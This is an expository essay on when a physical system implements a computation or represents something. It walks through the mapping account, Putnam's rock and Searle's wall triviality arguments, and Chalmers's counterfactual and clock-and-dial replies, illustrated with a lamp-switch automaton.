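# When a physical system counts as implementing a computation or representing something

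## What it means to say that a physical system runs a computation

Algorithms, programs and idealized machines are mathematical objects, abstract in the way numbers are. Logicians such as Alan Turing and Alonzo Church began to define them exactly in the 1930s. Laptops and pocket calculators are physical systems that compute, and so are brains, according to many theories in psychology and neuroscience. When we say that a laptop is running a sorting program, we claim that the laptop, a physical object, stands in a particular relation to the program, an abstract object. Philosophers call this relation implementation.

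The mathematical theory of computation does not determine which physical systems run a computation. A theorem about a sorting algorithm, for example, holds whether or not any machine has ever run the algorithm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains, an account of implementation has to fill this gap, and it ought to explain what a calculator has that an ordinary rock lacks. Kersten (2026), in the book review *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation*, asks which systems compute, comparing a smartphone, a laptop and a human brain with a bucket of water, a rock and a solar system. The obvious answer, that only the first group computes, is surprisingly hard to defend.

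Simulating a physical system on a computer doesn't show that the system itself implements a computation. When meteorologists simulate a hurricane, for example, the computer is computing, but the hurricane may not be.

### A two-state machine and a lamp switch

A finite automaton is one of the simplest abstract machines. It has a finite number of internal states, a finite number of possible inputs and outputs, and a table that lists the next state and the output the machine produces for each combination of state and input. The table defines the machine completely, so a formal state has no physical properties or internal structure, only its place in the table.

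For example, a machine can receive 0s and 1s one at a time and keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It needs two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even.

| Current state | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Even | "even" |
| Even | 1 | Odd | "odd" |
| Odd | 0 | Odd | "odd" |
| Odd | 1 | Even | "even" |

Given the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the machine moves to Odd on the first 1, stays there on the 0, returns to Even on the second 1, and moves to Odd again on the last 1. This is the right answer, since the string contains three 1s. The machine does not record that there were three. Even after a million inputs, its state shows only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

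Pressing a lamp's push-button switch turns the lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. We can divide time into seconds, with at most one press in each, and count a second with a press as the input 1 and a second without one as the input 0. The switch's off position corresponds to Even and its on position to Odd, while a dark lamp stands for the output "even" and a lit lamp for "odd". Each row of the table then has a physical counterpart. If the switch is off and nobody presses it, it stays off (first row). If it is off and someone presses it, it goes on (second row). The other two rows work the same way, so the switch implements the automaton.

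The example doesn't depend on electricity, and a retractable ballpoint pen would work too, since each click either extends or retracts the tip. The switch's positions can also be mapped to the automaton's states in a second way. If we match on with Even and off with Odd, and swap the outputs accordingly, all four rows are still correct. The only difference is that the lamp must now be on at the start.

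### The mapping account

The switch suggests a general definition. For an automaton without inputs or outputs it goes like this:

A physical system implements an automaton if some function *f* maps the system's physical states to the automaton's formal states such that, whenever physical state *p* leads to physical state *q*, the automaton's transition table takes *f*(*p*) to *f*(*q*).

If the system has inputs and outputs, *f* must map those too. Whenever the system is in state *p*, receives input *i*, moves to state *q* and produces output *o*, the table must take the pair *f*(*p*), *f*(*i*) to the pair *f*(*q*), *f*(*o*). In the first matching above, *f*(off) = Even, *f*(on) = Odd and *f*(press) = 1.

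This is the mapping account of implementation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to papers Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s, and Peter Godfrey-Smith named it the "simple mapping account" in 2009. "Whenever" here covers only what the system actually does during the period in question. Several philosophers have since added requirements, mainly that the system would also have made the right transitions in circumstances that never came up.

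The function *f* groups many physical states together. "Off" covers a huge number of physical conditions, with the spring a little warmer or cooler and the contacts slightly closer or further apart, and *f* maps all of them to Even. Some grouping is unavoidable, because ordinary physics ascribes uncountably many states to a system and an automaton has only finitely many. The function also leaves things out, such as the colour of the lampshade, which corresponds to nothing in the table. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, explains that *f* only has to preserve the structure of the program, even if much of what goes on in the physical object plays no part. It need not be an isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence in both directions. On the mapping account, then, anyone trying to show that a system implements an automaton may choose which physical states to group together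 and which differences to ignore, and the definition puts no limit on either choice.

Even so, the account has clear appeal. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, defends it as minimal, neutral and general because it takes the mathematical theory of computation as it stands and adds no substantial assumption about what computers are made of or what they are for. That neutrality fits the belief, widespread in the study of the mind, that creatures with very different bodies could share a mental state. If thinking is computing, and a computation can run on any material that supports the right transitions, then a human, a Martian and a robot could all have the same thought.

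The mapping account also applies to machines far more complex than simple automata, because any model of computation that consists of states and rules for getting from one to the next can take the automaton's place. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) shows how to treat the machine's whole condition at a given moment as one long list. The list contains the internal state of the head and, for every square of the tape, the symbol on it and a mark for whether the head is there. The machine's rules then determine which list follows which. For a program in an ordinary programming language, the list would hold the values of its variables and the point the program has reached. Chalmers places stricter conditions on the physical system than the mapping account does, but both can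 use this translation.

### Some computations, many, or all

How many things compute, on such an account? Three claims are in circulation, and the objections to them differ a good deal in force.

The weakest claim is that every physical system implements some computation. This is hard to deny, because any object satisfies the table of an automaton with only one state, since we can map everything the object does onto that state. Tables for slightly richer automata are also easy to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map the first and third temperatures onto 0 and the second and fourth onto 1, then on the mapping account the rock has implemented a machine that alternates between two states, 0, 1, 0, 1.

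A stronger claim is that every system implements many computations. This is plainly true of computers. Chalmers mentions that the machine on his desk is running a text editor and a clock program at the same time, along with parts of each, and argues that anything implementing a complicated computation will implement many simpler ones too. The lamp switch, for example, implements the one-state automaton as well as the parity machine. Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher who wants a stricter account, raises this as an objection. He points out that a galaxy fits one computational description if the modeller divides space into large cells, another if the cells are small, and so on without end. It seems odd to say that the galaxy is performing all of these computations.

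Chalmers is untroubled by either claim. He grants that a stomach implements some computation, but says that this isn't what makes it a stomach, and that something else could implement the same computation without digesting anything. His critics reply that if rocks and stomachs compute in the same sense as laptops, the word "computer" no longer distinguishes the machines that engineers build. They have a point about the word. But a rock that implements a two-state flip-flop isn't implementing the computation that a laptop uses to sort a million names. As long as different systems implement different computations, saying which one a given system implements is still informative.

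The strongest claim is that every system, or every system with enough going on inside it, implements every computation. Philosophers call this unlimited pancomputationalism, and Putnam and John Searle argued for it with their examples of a rock and a wall. The term "triviality arguments" usually refers to arguments for this claim or something close to it. Shagrir describes what the claim would mean for computer science. Researchers have worked hard to find ways to split a number into its prime factors faster than by trying every possibility. If a rock already runs the slow method and all the faster ones, it is hard to say what anyone achieves by getting a computer to run one of them.

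The lamp switch suggests how someone could come to believe this. Counting presses in fours takes four states, and the switch's obvious states are just on and off. But if every press wears the contacts down slightly, and nothing else does, the degree of wear records the number of presses. We can then sort the degrees of wear into four groups: those left by 0, 4, 8 and so on presses, those left by 1, 5, 9 and so on, and likewise for the other two. Until the contacts wear out, each press moves the switch from one group to the next. The mapping account doesn't rule out this grouping, so it implies that the switch counts in fours and, by the same method, in fives or seventeens.

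### Representing is a different relation

Implementation is a relation between a physical system and an abstract computation, while representation is a relation between a physical state and whatever that state is about, such as a number, an edge in the visual scene or a person in the next room. Saying that the lit lamp means "odd" conflates the two. Philosophers call the representing physical state or structure the vehicle, and what it represents the content.

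Suppose someone fixes the push-button to the door frame of a darkroom, and the only photographer who uses the room presses the button every time they enter or leave. The lamp is off when the room is empty, so a lit lamp represents that the room is occupied. The vehicle is the switch's on position, and the content is that somebody is inside. If someone moves the same switch to a workshop, where the foreman presses it whenever a delivery van leaves or returns, the content becomes that the van is out, while the vehicle and the automaton stay the same.

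Implementation and representation can also fail separately. If the photographer enters without pressing the button, the lamp stays dark and misrepresents the room as empty, but the switch has still followed its table, which specifies no change without a press. A painting represents its sitter, but hardly anyone would say that it implements an algorithm.

Some philosophers nevertheless hold that computing depends on representing. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation", and Shagrir defends a related view, that a computing system must both implement some formal structure and have states that represent something. Chalmers's definition of implementation, by contrast, doesn't mention content. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, holds that a computational description maps physical states onto the arguments and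 values of a mathematical function (its inputs and results), and so specifies the causal organization behind a capacity such as detecting edges. On this account, the lamp switch computes addition in which 1 plus 1 makes 0, and someone could know this without knowing whether the lamp was keeping track of photographers or vans.

But representation has its own mapping problem. If a system represents a structure merely because someone can map its states onto that structure, then systems may count as representing structures as easily as they count as implementing computations. Researchers who map the internal activity of an artificial neural network onto the grammar of a sentence have run into this problem.

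### Computational sufficiency

The question of when a physical system implements a computation matters for more than the meaning of the word "computer" because of a thesis about minds that Chalmers calls computational sufficiency. According to this thesis, implementing the right kind of computation is enough for having a mind and for having many particular mental properties. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) states it as the claim that there is a class of automata such that anything implementing one of them has a mind. This is stronger than the working assumption of much cognitive science, that computation provides a good framework for explaining how people see, remember and plan. A scientist could accept that assumption and still think that a mind needs something further, such as a body or a particular chemistry.

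Shagrir qualifies the thesis in two ways. It allows that what a thought is about may depend partly on the thinker's surroundings, so computation need not determine every aspect of a mental state. "Enough" also means enough given the actual laws of nature, so the thesis leaves open whether the same computation could occur without a mind if those laws were different.

Computational sufficiency has an absurd result when combined with the strongest of the three claims about implementation. If running some automaton is enough for having a mind, and a bucket of water runs every automaton, then the bucket has a mind. Schweizer breaks the reasoning into steps to find the source of the problem. The first three premises are that a bucket of water has no mind, that a certain formal architecture is fundamental to human cognition, and that some mapping exists from the molecules in the bucket to that architecture.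 These premises are consistent, and sharing a formal description with a brain may be no more of a problem than sharing its weight. The contradiction arises only if we add that anything implementing the architecture has a mind. Schweizer would give up that last premise and keep the mapping account, whereas Chalmers keeps the premise and makes the account of implementation stricter.

Schweizer remarks that nobody thinks the mapping account threatens electrical engineering. Whoever installs the lamp switch decides that on means Odd and ignores the wear on the contacts, and the countless other mappings do no harm because nobody uses them. Those unused mappings would matter if computational sufficiency were true, meaning that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. On the mapping account, a system implements a computation if a suitable mapping exists, whether or not anyone has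 ever thought of it, so a mapping that nobody will ever use would be enough to give the bucket a mind.

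## How Putnam and Searle argue that a rock or a wall runs any program

In the 1970s the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss asked his colleagues to consider a pail of water standing in the sun. Its molecules move constantly and pass through an immense number of arrangements. As Shagrir reports the example, anyone who sorted those arrangements into suitable categories could take the pail to implement the functional organization of a human being. A person's functional organization is the pattern of causes and effects that links their inputs, inner states and outputs.

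William Lycan, who published the example in 1981, took it to be about chance. The water might happen to match a person's organization for some stretch of time, but this would be so unlikely that a believer in computational sufficiency could dismiss it. Later arguments conclude instead that a match is always available, because anyone looking for one can choose the categories.

### Searle's wall

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, began from a point his opponents often made, that people can build computers out of almost anything. Ned Block had described logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn had imagined a flock of pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine. Searle thought this ought to alarm them. Nobody says that you can make a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce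 a particular physical effect. On the definition of computation that Searle took from Turing, a computer only needs states to which someone can assign 0s and 1s so that the transitions match the program's. Searle concluded that someone could assign 0s and 1s in this way to the states of any object.

Searle's example was the wall behind him. He said it was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, "because there is some pattern of molecule movements which is isomorphic with" the program's formal structure. He argued that a big enough wall would run any program, including whatever program the brain runs.

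Searle asserts that the pattern exists and gives no proof. Shagrir also points out that Searle never settles whether "digital computer" means an object that runs at least one program or a universal machine that can run them all. Jack Copeland supplied the missing proof in 1996, under certain assumptions. His proof covers any object with enough distinguishable parts and any program for a machine with registers, the small stores in which a processor holds the numbers it is working on. Some way of labelling the object's parts as registers makes the object fit the whole specification, provided that a register may be one part of the object at one moment and another part at the next. Copeland took this as a reason to reject the notion of implementation that allows it, rather than concluding that walls do word processing.

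### Is syntax part of physics?

Searle regarded the wall as a symptom of a deeper problem, that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". Syntax, for him, is the formal side of a computation, its 0s and 1s and the rules for changing them. He argues that a voltage counts as a 0 only relative to somebody who treats it as one, whereas an object has its mass whether or not anyone is around. He compares computers with chairs. We might find natural objects shaped like chairs, and we could sit on them, but nothing in nature functions as a chair until someone uses it or regards it as one.

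Searle separates the claim that a wall runs any program from the claim that computation is something we assign. He says that tightening the definition of computation could probably block the universal result. A more realistic definition, he suggests, would include causal relations among the program's states, whether anyone can program and control the mechanism, and how it is situated in the world. He adds that programmers and engineers regard the universal result as a quirk of Turing's definitions, and that we should respect this. But he denies that a better definition would help with his question about the brain. It would shorten the list of objects to which we can assign a given computation, but we would still be assigning it, so showing that the wall doesn't run WordStar doesn't refute his second claim.

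How firmly Searle holds this is less clear. In the address he says that, given how we have defined computation, no fact about the brain could make its processes computational. He is more careful in a reply in The New York Review of Books, where he says that nobody has so far given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically digital computers, but does not rule out that somebody could.

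Searle can still say that a laptop computes, because its user supplies the interpretation. He also accepts that a person doing long division on paper really carries out an algorithm, because that person consciously follows its steps. But the brain's unconscious processes have no user, and on his view they don't consciously follow rules either. He is therefore arguing against cognitive scientists who hope to discover programs running in the brain the way biologists discovered photosynthesis in leaves.

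The best answer to the chair comparison distinguishes being interpreted from being interpretable. In *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, Chrisley grants that an object is interpreted as a particular 25-state Turing machine only if somebody interprets it that way. But whether it *could* be interpreted that way, under fixed and demanding rules, also depends on the object. Many objects would pass this test, though far more would fail, and those that pass have something objective in common.

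But this answer needs demanding rules. If every object could be interpreted as every machine, we would learn nothing from an object passing the test, and what it computes would depend entirely on the observer. So Searle's deeper claim depends more on the wall argument than he admits. He also grants that we could discover in his own brain a pattern of events isomorphic to a run of the text editor vi. A defender of the mapping account can reply that this is all they meant by finding vi in a brain. The remaining dispute is then over whether the word "computation" covers the pattern alone or also somebody's use of it.

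Chrisley also discusses a worry from his conversations with Searle. Even if stricter rules mean that each system implements many computations rather than all of them, somebody still has to pick the one that counts as the system's mind, and the choice looks arbitrary. Chrisley replies that cognitive science doesn't need a unique description. Most of the computations might have no corresponding mental state, and if two of them do, the same person could have both states without conflict, just as someone can be happy that it is Friday and believe that it is raining.

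### Putnam's seven minutes

Putnam published a theorem in the appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), two years before Searle's address. According to the theorem, every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, as sunlight and wind affect a rock. The theorem counts against Putnam's own proposal, from the 1960s, that mental states are the states of an automaton.

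The proof starts with automata that have no inputs or outputs, so the table gives just one next state for each state. It also assumes a physical principle that Putnam calls the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, which says that a system is in different maximal states at different times. A maximal state is the system's total physical condition, specified in perfect detail. Putnam justifies the principle by arguing that nothing shields an ordinary object from natural clocks. Light and gravity reach the rock from changing bodies, so the rock is never in quite the same condition twice.

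Chalmers accepts this principle for the sake of argument. He notes that signals from several sources might cancel out and let a system repeat itself, but thinks the theorem would still be troubling if it covered only systems that do not repeat. Chrisley argues that Putnam can guarantee the principle only by counting a state's position in time as part of the state, and that states defined this way cannot play the causal role the proof later requires. Still, it is hard to believe that every particle and field in a rock would return to exactly its earlier state within a few minutes.

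The construction then goes as follows.

1. Choose a rock and a period, say from 12:00 to 12:07, and divide the period into seven one-minute intervals.
2. Collect every maximal state that the rock passes through during the first minute and call the collection *s1*. Do the same for the other minutes, up to *s7*. Each collection is a region of the rock's phase space, an abstract space with one point for every maximal state the rock could be in. An interval includes the instant at which it begins but not the one at which it ends, so the rock is always in exactly one region.
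3. Choose an automaton. Putnam's has two states, A and B, and each leads to the other. Starting from A, it runs ABABABA over seven steps.
4. Define a physical state *a* as "*s1* or *s3* or *s5* or *s7*", and a physical state *b* as "*s2* or *s4* or *s6*".
5. Map *a* to A and *b* to B.

| Interval | Region the rock is in | Grouped physical state | Formal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | *s1* | *a* | A |
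| 12:01–12:02 | *s2* | *b* | B |
| 12:02–12:03 | *s3* | *a* | A |
| 12:03–12:04 | *s4* | *b* | B |
| 12:04–12:05 | *s5* | *a* | A |
| 12:05–12:06 | *s6* | *b* | B |
| 12:06–12:07 | *s7* | *a* | A |

During these seven minutes, whenever the rock leaves *a* it enters *b*, and whenever it leaves *b* it enters *a*. The automaton's table has the same two transitions, so on the mapping account the rock has implemented the automaton.

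Chrisley explains why the rock must never be in the same physical state twice. If, during the third minute, it returned to a state it had been in during the second, that state would belong to both *s2* and *s3*. The mapping would then assign it two formal states, *b* and *a*, but an automaton can be in only one state at a time.

### The same rock as a turning wheel

The recipe doesn't depend on this particular automaton. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, applies it to an automaton with three states. He also describes a three-state machine from Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a wheel that clicks round by 120 degrees every second unless someone puts the brake on. With the brake off, the wheel cycles through its three positions, *q1*, *q2* and *q3*, in that order. In place of the rock, Bishop uses a counter that never returns to an earlier reading,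 such as a car's milometer, and maps the first and fourth readings to *q1*, the second and fifth to *q2*, and the third and sixth to *q3*.

The rock will do just as well, and over the same seven minutes.

| State of the wheel | Grouped physical state of the rock | Minutes beginning at |
|---|---|---|
| *q1* | *s1* or *s4* or *s7* | 12:00, 12:03, 12:06 |
| *q2* | *s2* or *s5* | 12:01, 12:04 |
| *q3* | *s3* or *s6* | 12:02, 12:05 |

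The rock has now implemented both automata at once. For any other automaton, we match each state in its run, in order, with one of the rock's regions, then group the regions matched with the same formal state. A longer run only needs shorter intervals, since seven minutes can be divided into a million intervals as well as into seven. A word processor on a machine with finite memory also has finitely many states, so the method covers WordStar running without keyboard input.

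Chalmers points out that the state *a* in Putnam's proof is a fixed set of total physical conditions, and the clock times only pick out its members. The phrase "the towns where the circus stopped on a Monday" likewise uses a day of the week to pick out a fixed list of towns. If the rock somehow returned at three o'clock to its condition at 12:00, it would be in *a* again. Readers sometimes object that Putnam cheats by using states that change over time, so that *a* is one thing at 12:00 and something else at 12:02, but Chalmers says this misreads the proof.

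Putnam's mapping stays the same between 12:00 and 12:07, so Chrisley comes close to the misreading when he writes that Putnam would have us continually modify it to keep the rock in step with the automaton. He does have a point about later times, because someone has to add new regions to *a* and *b* to carry the run past 12:07. The complaint about shifting states better fits Copeland's reconstruction of the wall, where a register moves from one part of the object to another.

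### The causal step

Putnam does not think it is enough for the right states to follow one another, so he tries to show that the rock's being in *a* causes it to enter *b*. A computer can, for example, show an animation of a Turing machine in which every state appears in the correct order. Chrisley observes that we would say the screen depicts a Turing machine but is not one, because the picture of one state does not cause the picture of the next.

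For this he uses another physical principle, that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous except at isolated points. The fields inside the rock must therefore join up with the fields at its surface. Putnam argues that the rock's interior at one time would not join up with its surface at another, so the surface conditions at any instant single out one interior from all those the rock has during the seven minutes. If a being with unlimited mathematical ability knew that the rock was in *a* at some instant, and knew the surface conditions at that instant, it could work out the rock's total state. Given the surface conditions from then on and the laws of nature, it could also work out that the rock will enter *b*.

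Putnam holds that in mathematical physics causal connection amounts to predictability of this kind. His own example shows how weak this notion is. Smith breaks a glass by dropping a stone on it, and his face happens to twitch just as he lets go. Suppose the only other possibility was that he neither dropped the stone nor twitched. The mathematical being can then predict the broken glass as reliably from the twitch as from the stone, though we would ordinarily say that the stone broke the glass and the twitch had nothing to do with it. Chrisley concludes that causation in Putnam's sense is too weak to support a claim about computing. Chalmers objects that the being should not be given information about what will happen at the surface later.

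These are serious objections to the theorem as Putnam states it, but weaker objections to the construction alone. If the mapping account requires only that one state follow another, the two tables already satisfy it without the causal step.

### Systems with the right behaviour

Putnam agrees that the result for machines without inputs does not simply carry over to machines with them. He says we can't map inputs and outputs as freely as internal states, because our purposes usually restrict what can count as an input or an output. He therefore argues for the more limited claim that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has those inputs and outputs.

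The lamp switch, with its button presses, shows how this works. The parity machine outputs "odd" or "even" according to the number of 1s so far. A larger automaton gives the same outputs by counting the 1s in fours. Its states are Zero, One, Two and Three, and it outputs "odd" whenever it moves to or stays in One or Three. The two automata behave the same way but differ in internal structure. Suppose the switch receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, one per second, and let *s1* to *s5* now stand for its total physical states at the start of each second.

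| Total state of the switch | Next input | Output produced | Parity machine | Counter in fours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s1* | 1 | "odd" | Even | Zero |
| *s2* | 0 | "odd" | Odd | One |
| *s3* | 1 | "even" | Odd | One |
| *s4* | 1 | "odd" | Even | Two |
| *s5* | | | Odd | Three |

If we map *s1* to Zero, "*s2* or *s3*" to One, *s4* to Two and *s5* to Three, every transition that occurred and every output agrees with the counter's table. The wear on the contacts is irrelevant, and the five total states only have to differ, because the counter's table determines which of them are grouped together.

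Bishop explains why the method still works for an automaton with inputs. Such an automaton can branch, since its next state depends on the input. But once the inputs for a given period are fixed, it follows a single path. Turing's wheel, for example, keeps turning if the brake stays off and stays where it is if the brake stays on. In both cases it goes through a single sequence of states, as the automaton with A and B does, so the method used for the rock applies again.

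Chalmers gives an example of two automata whose internal workings differ much more. One outputs 0 whatever it receives. The other receives a number, exhaustively calculates whether it is prime, and outputs 0 at every step whatever the result. Nobody could tell them apart from the outside. Most people would say that a simple device built to implement the first does not implement the second, but if Putnam is right, it implements both.

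### From functionalism to behaviourism

Putnam draws his main conclusion from this version. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role, meaning its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop. Behaviourists had left out the other mental states and held that being in pain is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. The usual objection is that two creatures could have all the same dispositions and still differ mentally, because different processes connect their inputs with their outputs. Computational functionalists believed they could account for that difference by saying that the two creatures run different algorithms.

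Two pupils might give the same answers to multiplication problems at the same speed, one by working through the digits and the other by recalling an enormous memorized table. A functionalist wants to say that their minds work differently. But if every system with the right behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour, each pupil's brain implements the digit method, the memorized table and every other method that would have produced the same answers. Requiring a mind to run the right algorithm then excludes nobody who behaves correctly. Putnam therefore remarked, in a line Chalmers quotes, that "'functionalism', if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!"

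Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* shows that a functionalist gains little by replying that rocks have no minds because they lack the right inputs and outputs. If we define inputs and outputs purely by their role in the automaton, we can map them much as freely as internal states, and the rock again counts as having a mind. If they have to be specific physical things, such as signals from eyes and movements of limbs, the rock is excluded, but only because it has no eyes or limbs. Computational sufficiency was supposed to distinguish a person from a rock by the complexity of what happens inside, and on Putnam's result the two do not differ in that respect.

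### What the constructions take for granted

Shagrir states the argument as two premises. The first is that every physical object has states that map onto the states of every automaton in a way that preserves structure. The second is that implementation requires only such a mapping. Putnam's proof supports the first premise for finite automata, given his assumptions about physics. The second premise is the mapping account itself, and most critics attack it.

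The account puts no limit on which physical states may be grouped together. All the conditions that count as "off" for the lamp switch leave the circuit open, and an electrician could recognize a new one on sight. But the regions *s1*, *s3*, *s5* and *s7* need not share anything that *s2* lacks, except that they appear in the definition of *a*. If states could not be grouped this freely, the proof would fail at its fourth step. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings. Mark Sprevak, who has compared the triviality arguments, judges remedies for them partly by their drawbacks.

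The mapping is also fitted to the run afterwards. At 11:59 nobody could have said which conditions belong to *a*, because nobody knew which conditions the rock was about to pass through. A being that could foresee the rock's whole future might have written the mapping down in advance, but it too would have needed the automaton's run to know which region to put under which state. To treat seven minutes of a rock as the factoring of a large number, somebody must first work out, on another machine, every state that the factoring program goes through. The factors come from that machine, and the rock supplies only a series of distinct conditions. Chrisley makes a related point about prediction. We can predict what a laptop will do next from knowing which program it runs, but we can't use the mapping to predict the rock's condition at 12:08.

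Finally, the constructions cover only a single, actual run. This is easy to miss with Putnam's first automaton, because its table has only two transitions and both occur within two minutes. The counter in fours has eight rows in its table, one for each combination of a state and an input, and the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 use four of them. The mapping doesn't specify what the switch would have done if nobody had pressed the button in the first second, because it includes only physical states that occurred. Chalmers's main objection is that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the transitions that the run didn't use, had the relevant states and inputs occurred.

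## Requiring the right behaviour under circumstances that did not occur

Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock matches only a trace, the list of states that an automaton passes through on one run. Machines with very different transition tables can produce the same trace. A two-state machine that flips between A and B produces ABABABA, and so does a fifty-state machine if it starts in a part of its table where A and B alternate. Bishop, whose own version of the argument is about consciousness, claims only that every open system implements, over a limited period, the trace of an automaton running a given program on a given input.

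The counterfactual condition also covers transitions that a run didn't use, which fits the way we treat ordinary computers. Someone who types 17 × 23 into a calculator and reads 391 assumes that it would have shown 408 for 17 × 24. A piece of cardboard with "391" printed on it matches the actual run just as well, but we wouldn't use it as a calculator. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) remarks that computers are useful tools only because they are reliable in this counterfactual sense.

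### What the rock would have done

Suppose that at 12:03 a cloud had covered the sun, or somebody had kicked the rock. The rock would have been in *a* just before, as on the actual run. Just after, it would probably have been in some condition that it never went through between 12:00 and 12:07, and which therefore belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. So the step from *a* to *b* depended on the weather. The lamp switch is different, because pressing it turns an unlit lamp on whether or not the sun is out.

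Chalmers requires the transition from state *a* to state *b* to be lawful, meaning that the system must go on to *b* however it came to be in *a*. Putnam can't easily show that his rock meets this requirement. He relies on light and gravity from its surroundings to keep the rock from ever repeating a state, but those same influences make its transitions unreliable.

Putnam's method also matches no condition of the rock to states that the automaton never enters. Suppose an automaton has four states, where A leads to B, B leads to A, C leads to D, and D leads to A. If it starts in A, it alternates between A and B forever, so the method assigns the rock's conditions to A and B and none to C or D. We could pick a condition that the rock was never in, such as glowing at 900 degrees, and call it C, but we would have no reason to think that a rock in that condition would go on to whatever condition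 we had called D.

This problem is easy to miss if "whenever" is read loosely. If "whenever the rock is in *c*, it goes to *d*" covers only what happened during the seven minutes, it is true because the rock was never in *c*. "Whenever the rock is in *c*, it does not go to *d*" would be true for the same reason.

Chalmers therefore corrects the definition. A system implements an automaton without inputs if there is a mapping *f* from the system's physical states onto the automaton's formal states such that, for every transition *P* → *Q* in the table, being in any physical state that *f* maps to *P* causes the system to enter a state that *f* maps to *Q*. "Onto" means that every formal state has at least one physical state mapped to it. The definition thus covers every transition in the table, including any that the system never happened to make.

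Putnam had anticipated this kind of objection. In the body of his book he considers the demand that, if the rock had not been in *a*, it would not have gone into *b*. On David Lewis's analysis, the truth of such a statement depends on which possible situations without *a* are most similar to the actual one, and Putnam thought that similarity between possible situations was even vaguer than the notion he was trying to explain. Chalmers replies that his condition covers all the situations in which the system is in *a*, or perhaps most of them, however similar they are to the actual one, so it doesn't require comparing them. The law of gravity likewise applies to any two bodies with mass, and a force that appeared only between 12:00 and 12:07 today wouldn't count as a law.

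This reply seems fair, and it answers the example of the rock as Putnam describes it. It also answers Searle's example of the wall, whose molecules would almost certainly have moved in a quite different pattern if WordStar had been in a different state. But Chalmers goes on to show that very little is needed to overcome his own objection.

### A clock and a dial

A clock and a dial are enough. A clock, in Chalmers's sense, is any part of a system that reliably goes through a sequence of distinct states whatever happens around it. A dial is any part that can be in several states and stays in whichever one it is put in. Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain both. A mark on a rock can serve as a dial, and radioactive decay might provide a clock.

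For simplicity, suppose we tape a stopwatch and a knob to the rock. The stopwatch counts up from 1 and never resets. The knob has two positions; it is set to 1, and nobody touches it. We can now build a mapping for the four-state automaton above.

| Stopwatch | Knob at 1 | Knob at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | B | B |
| 5 | A | A |

The column for position 1 contains the actual run. Since C and D don't appear in it, we start the other column with C and fill in the states that follow according to the automaton's table. A then corresponds to the physical state "the stopwatch shows an odd number and the knob is at 1, or the stopwatch shows an odd number from 3 up and the knob is at 2". C corresponds only to a stopwatch reading of 1 with the knob at 2.

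This mapping meets the corrected definition. If the rock had been in the state matched with C, it would have moved to the state matched with D one tick later, because the stopwatch would have gone from 1 to 2 and the knob would have stayed put. A cloud or a kick wouldn't change this, provided the stopwatch is sturdy. If an automaton has more states that a run doesn't reach, we add knob positions until every state has a match. The stopwatch's last reading poses a small problem because no reading follows it. Chalmers avoids this by assuming a clock with infinitely many states, which he doesn't consider especially unrealistic.

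So every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, even under the counterfactual condition. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are unsuitable for describing minds. Each state has exactly one successor, so the states form only a few sequences that end in loops, which a clock and a dial can reproduce. A person's life also follows a single path, but the person would have acted differently if the world had been different. Chalmers compares a system that lacks this flexibility to a wind-up toy, or to a videotape of his life.

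One might object that a person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed has a mind but no inputs or outputs. Chalmers answers that such a person still has the required flexibility, because stimulating their optic nerve or visual cortex would change their internal state. We only need to draw the boundary for inputs further inside the nervous system.

### A record of every input

When an automaton has inputs, the corrected definition has to hold for every pair of a state and an input, including pairs that never occurred. The stopwatch fails this test. Suppose a reading of 1 matches Zero in the counter in fours, and the counter should go to One if the button is pressed during the first second and stay at Zero if it isn't. The stopwatch goes from 1 to 2 either way, so a reading of 2 would have to match both One and Zero, which the mapping doesn't allow. In general, the method fails wherever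 two different inputs can lead to the same physical state.

Chalmers therefore adds an input memory, a part of the system that enters a different state for every possible history of inputs. The worn contacts of the lamp switch are almost an input memory. Their wear records how many presses there have been, which is enough for counting in fours, but not when they happened. A complete input memory would be a strip of paper on which a pen writes 1 for each second with a press and 0 for each second without one.

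With the strip attached to the lamp switch, we can map each thing that might be written on it to a state of the counter, by working out on paper where those inputs would take the counter. The empty strip, "0" and "00" map to Zero; "1", "01" and "10" to One; "11" to Two; "111" to Three; and "1111" to Zero again. Every row of the counter's table then holds. For example, if the strip reads "10", which maps to One, and somebody presses the button, it becomes "101", which maps to Two, as the table requires when the counter is in One and receives a 1. If nobody presses, it becomes "100", which still maps to One. The outputs are right because the lamp's outputs already match the counter's. If an automaton has states that no series of inputs can reach from its starting state, we use a dial to cover them, as before.

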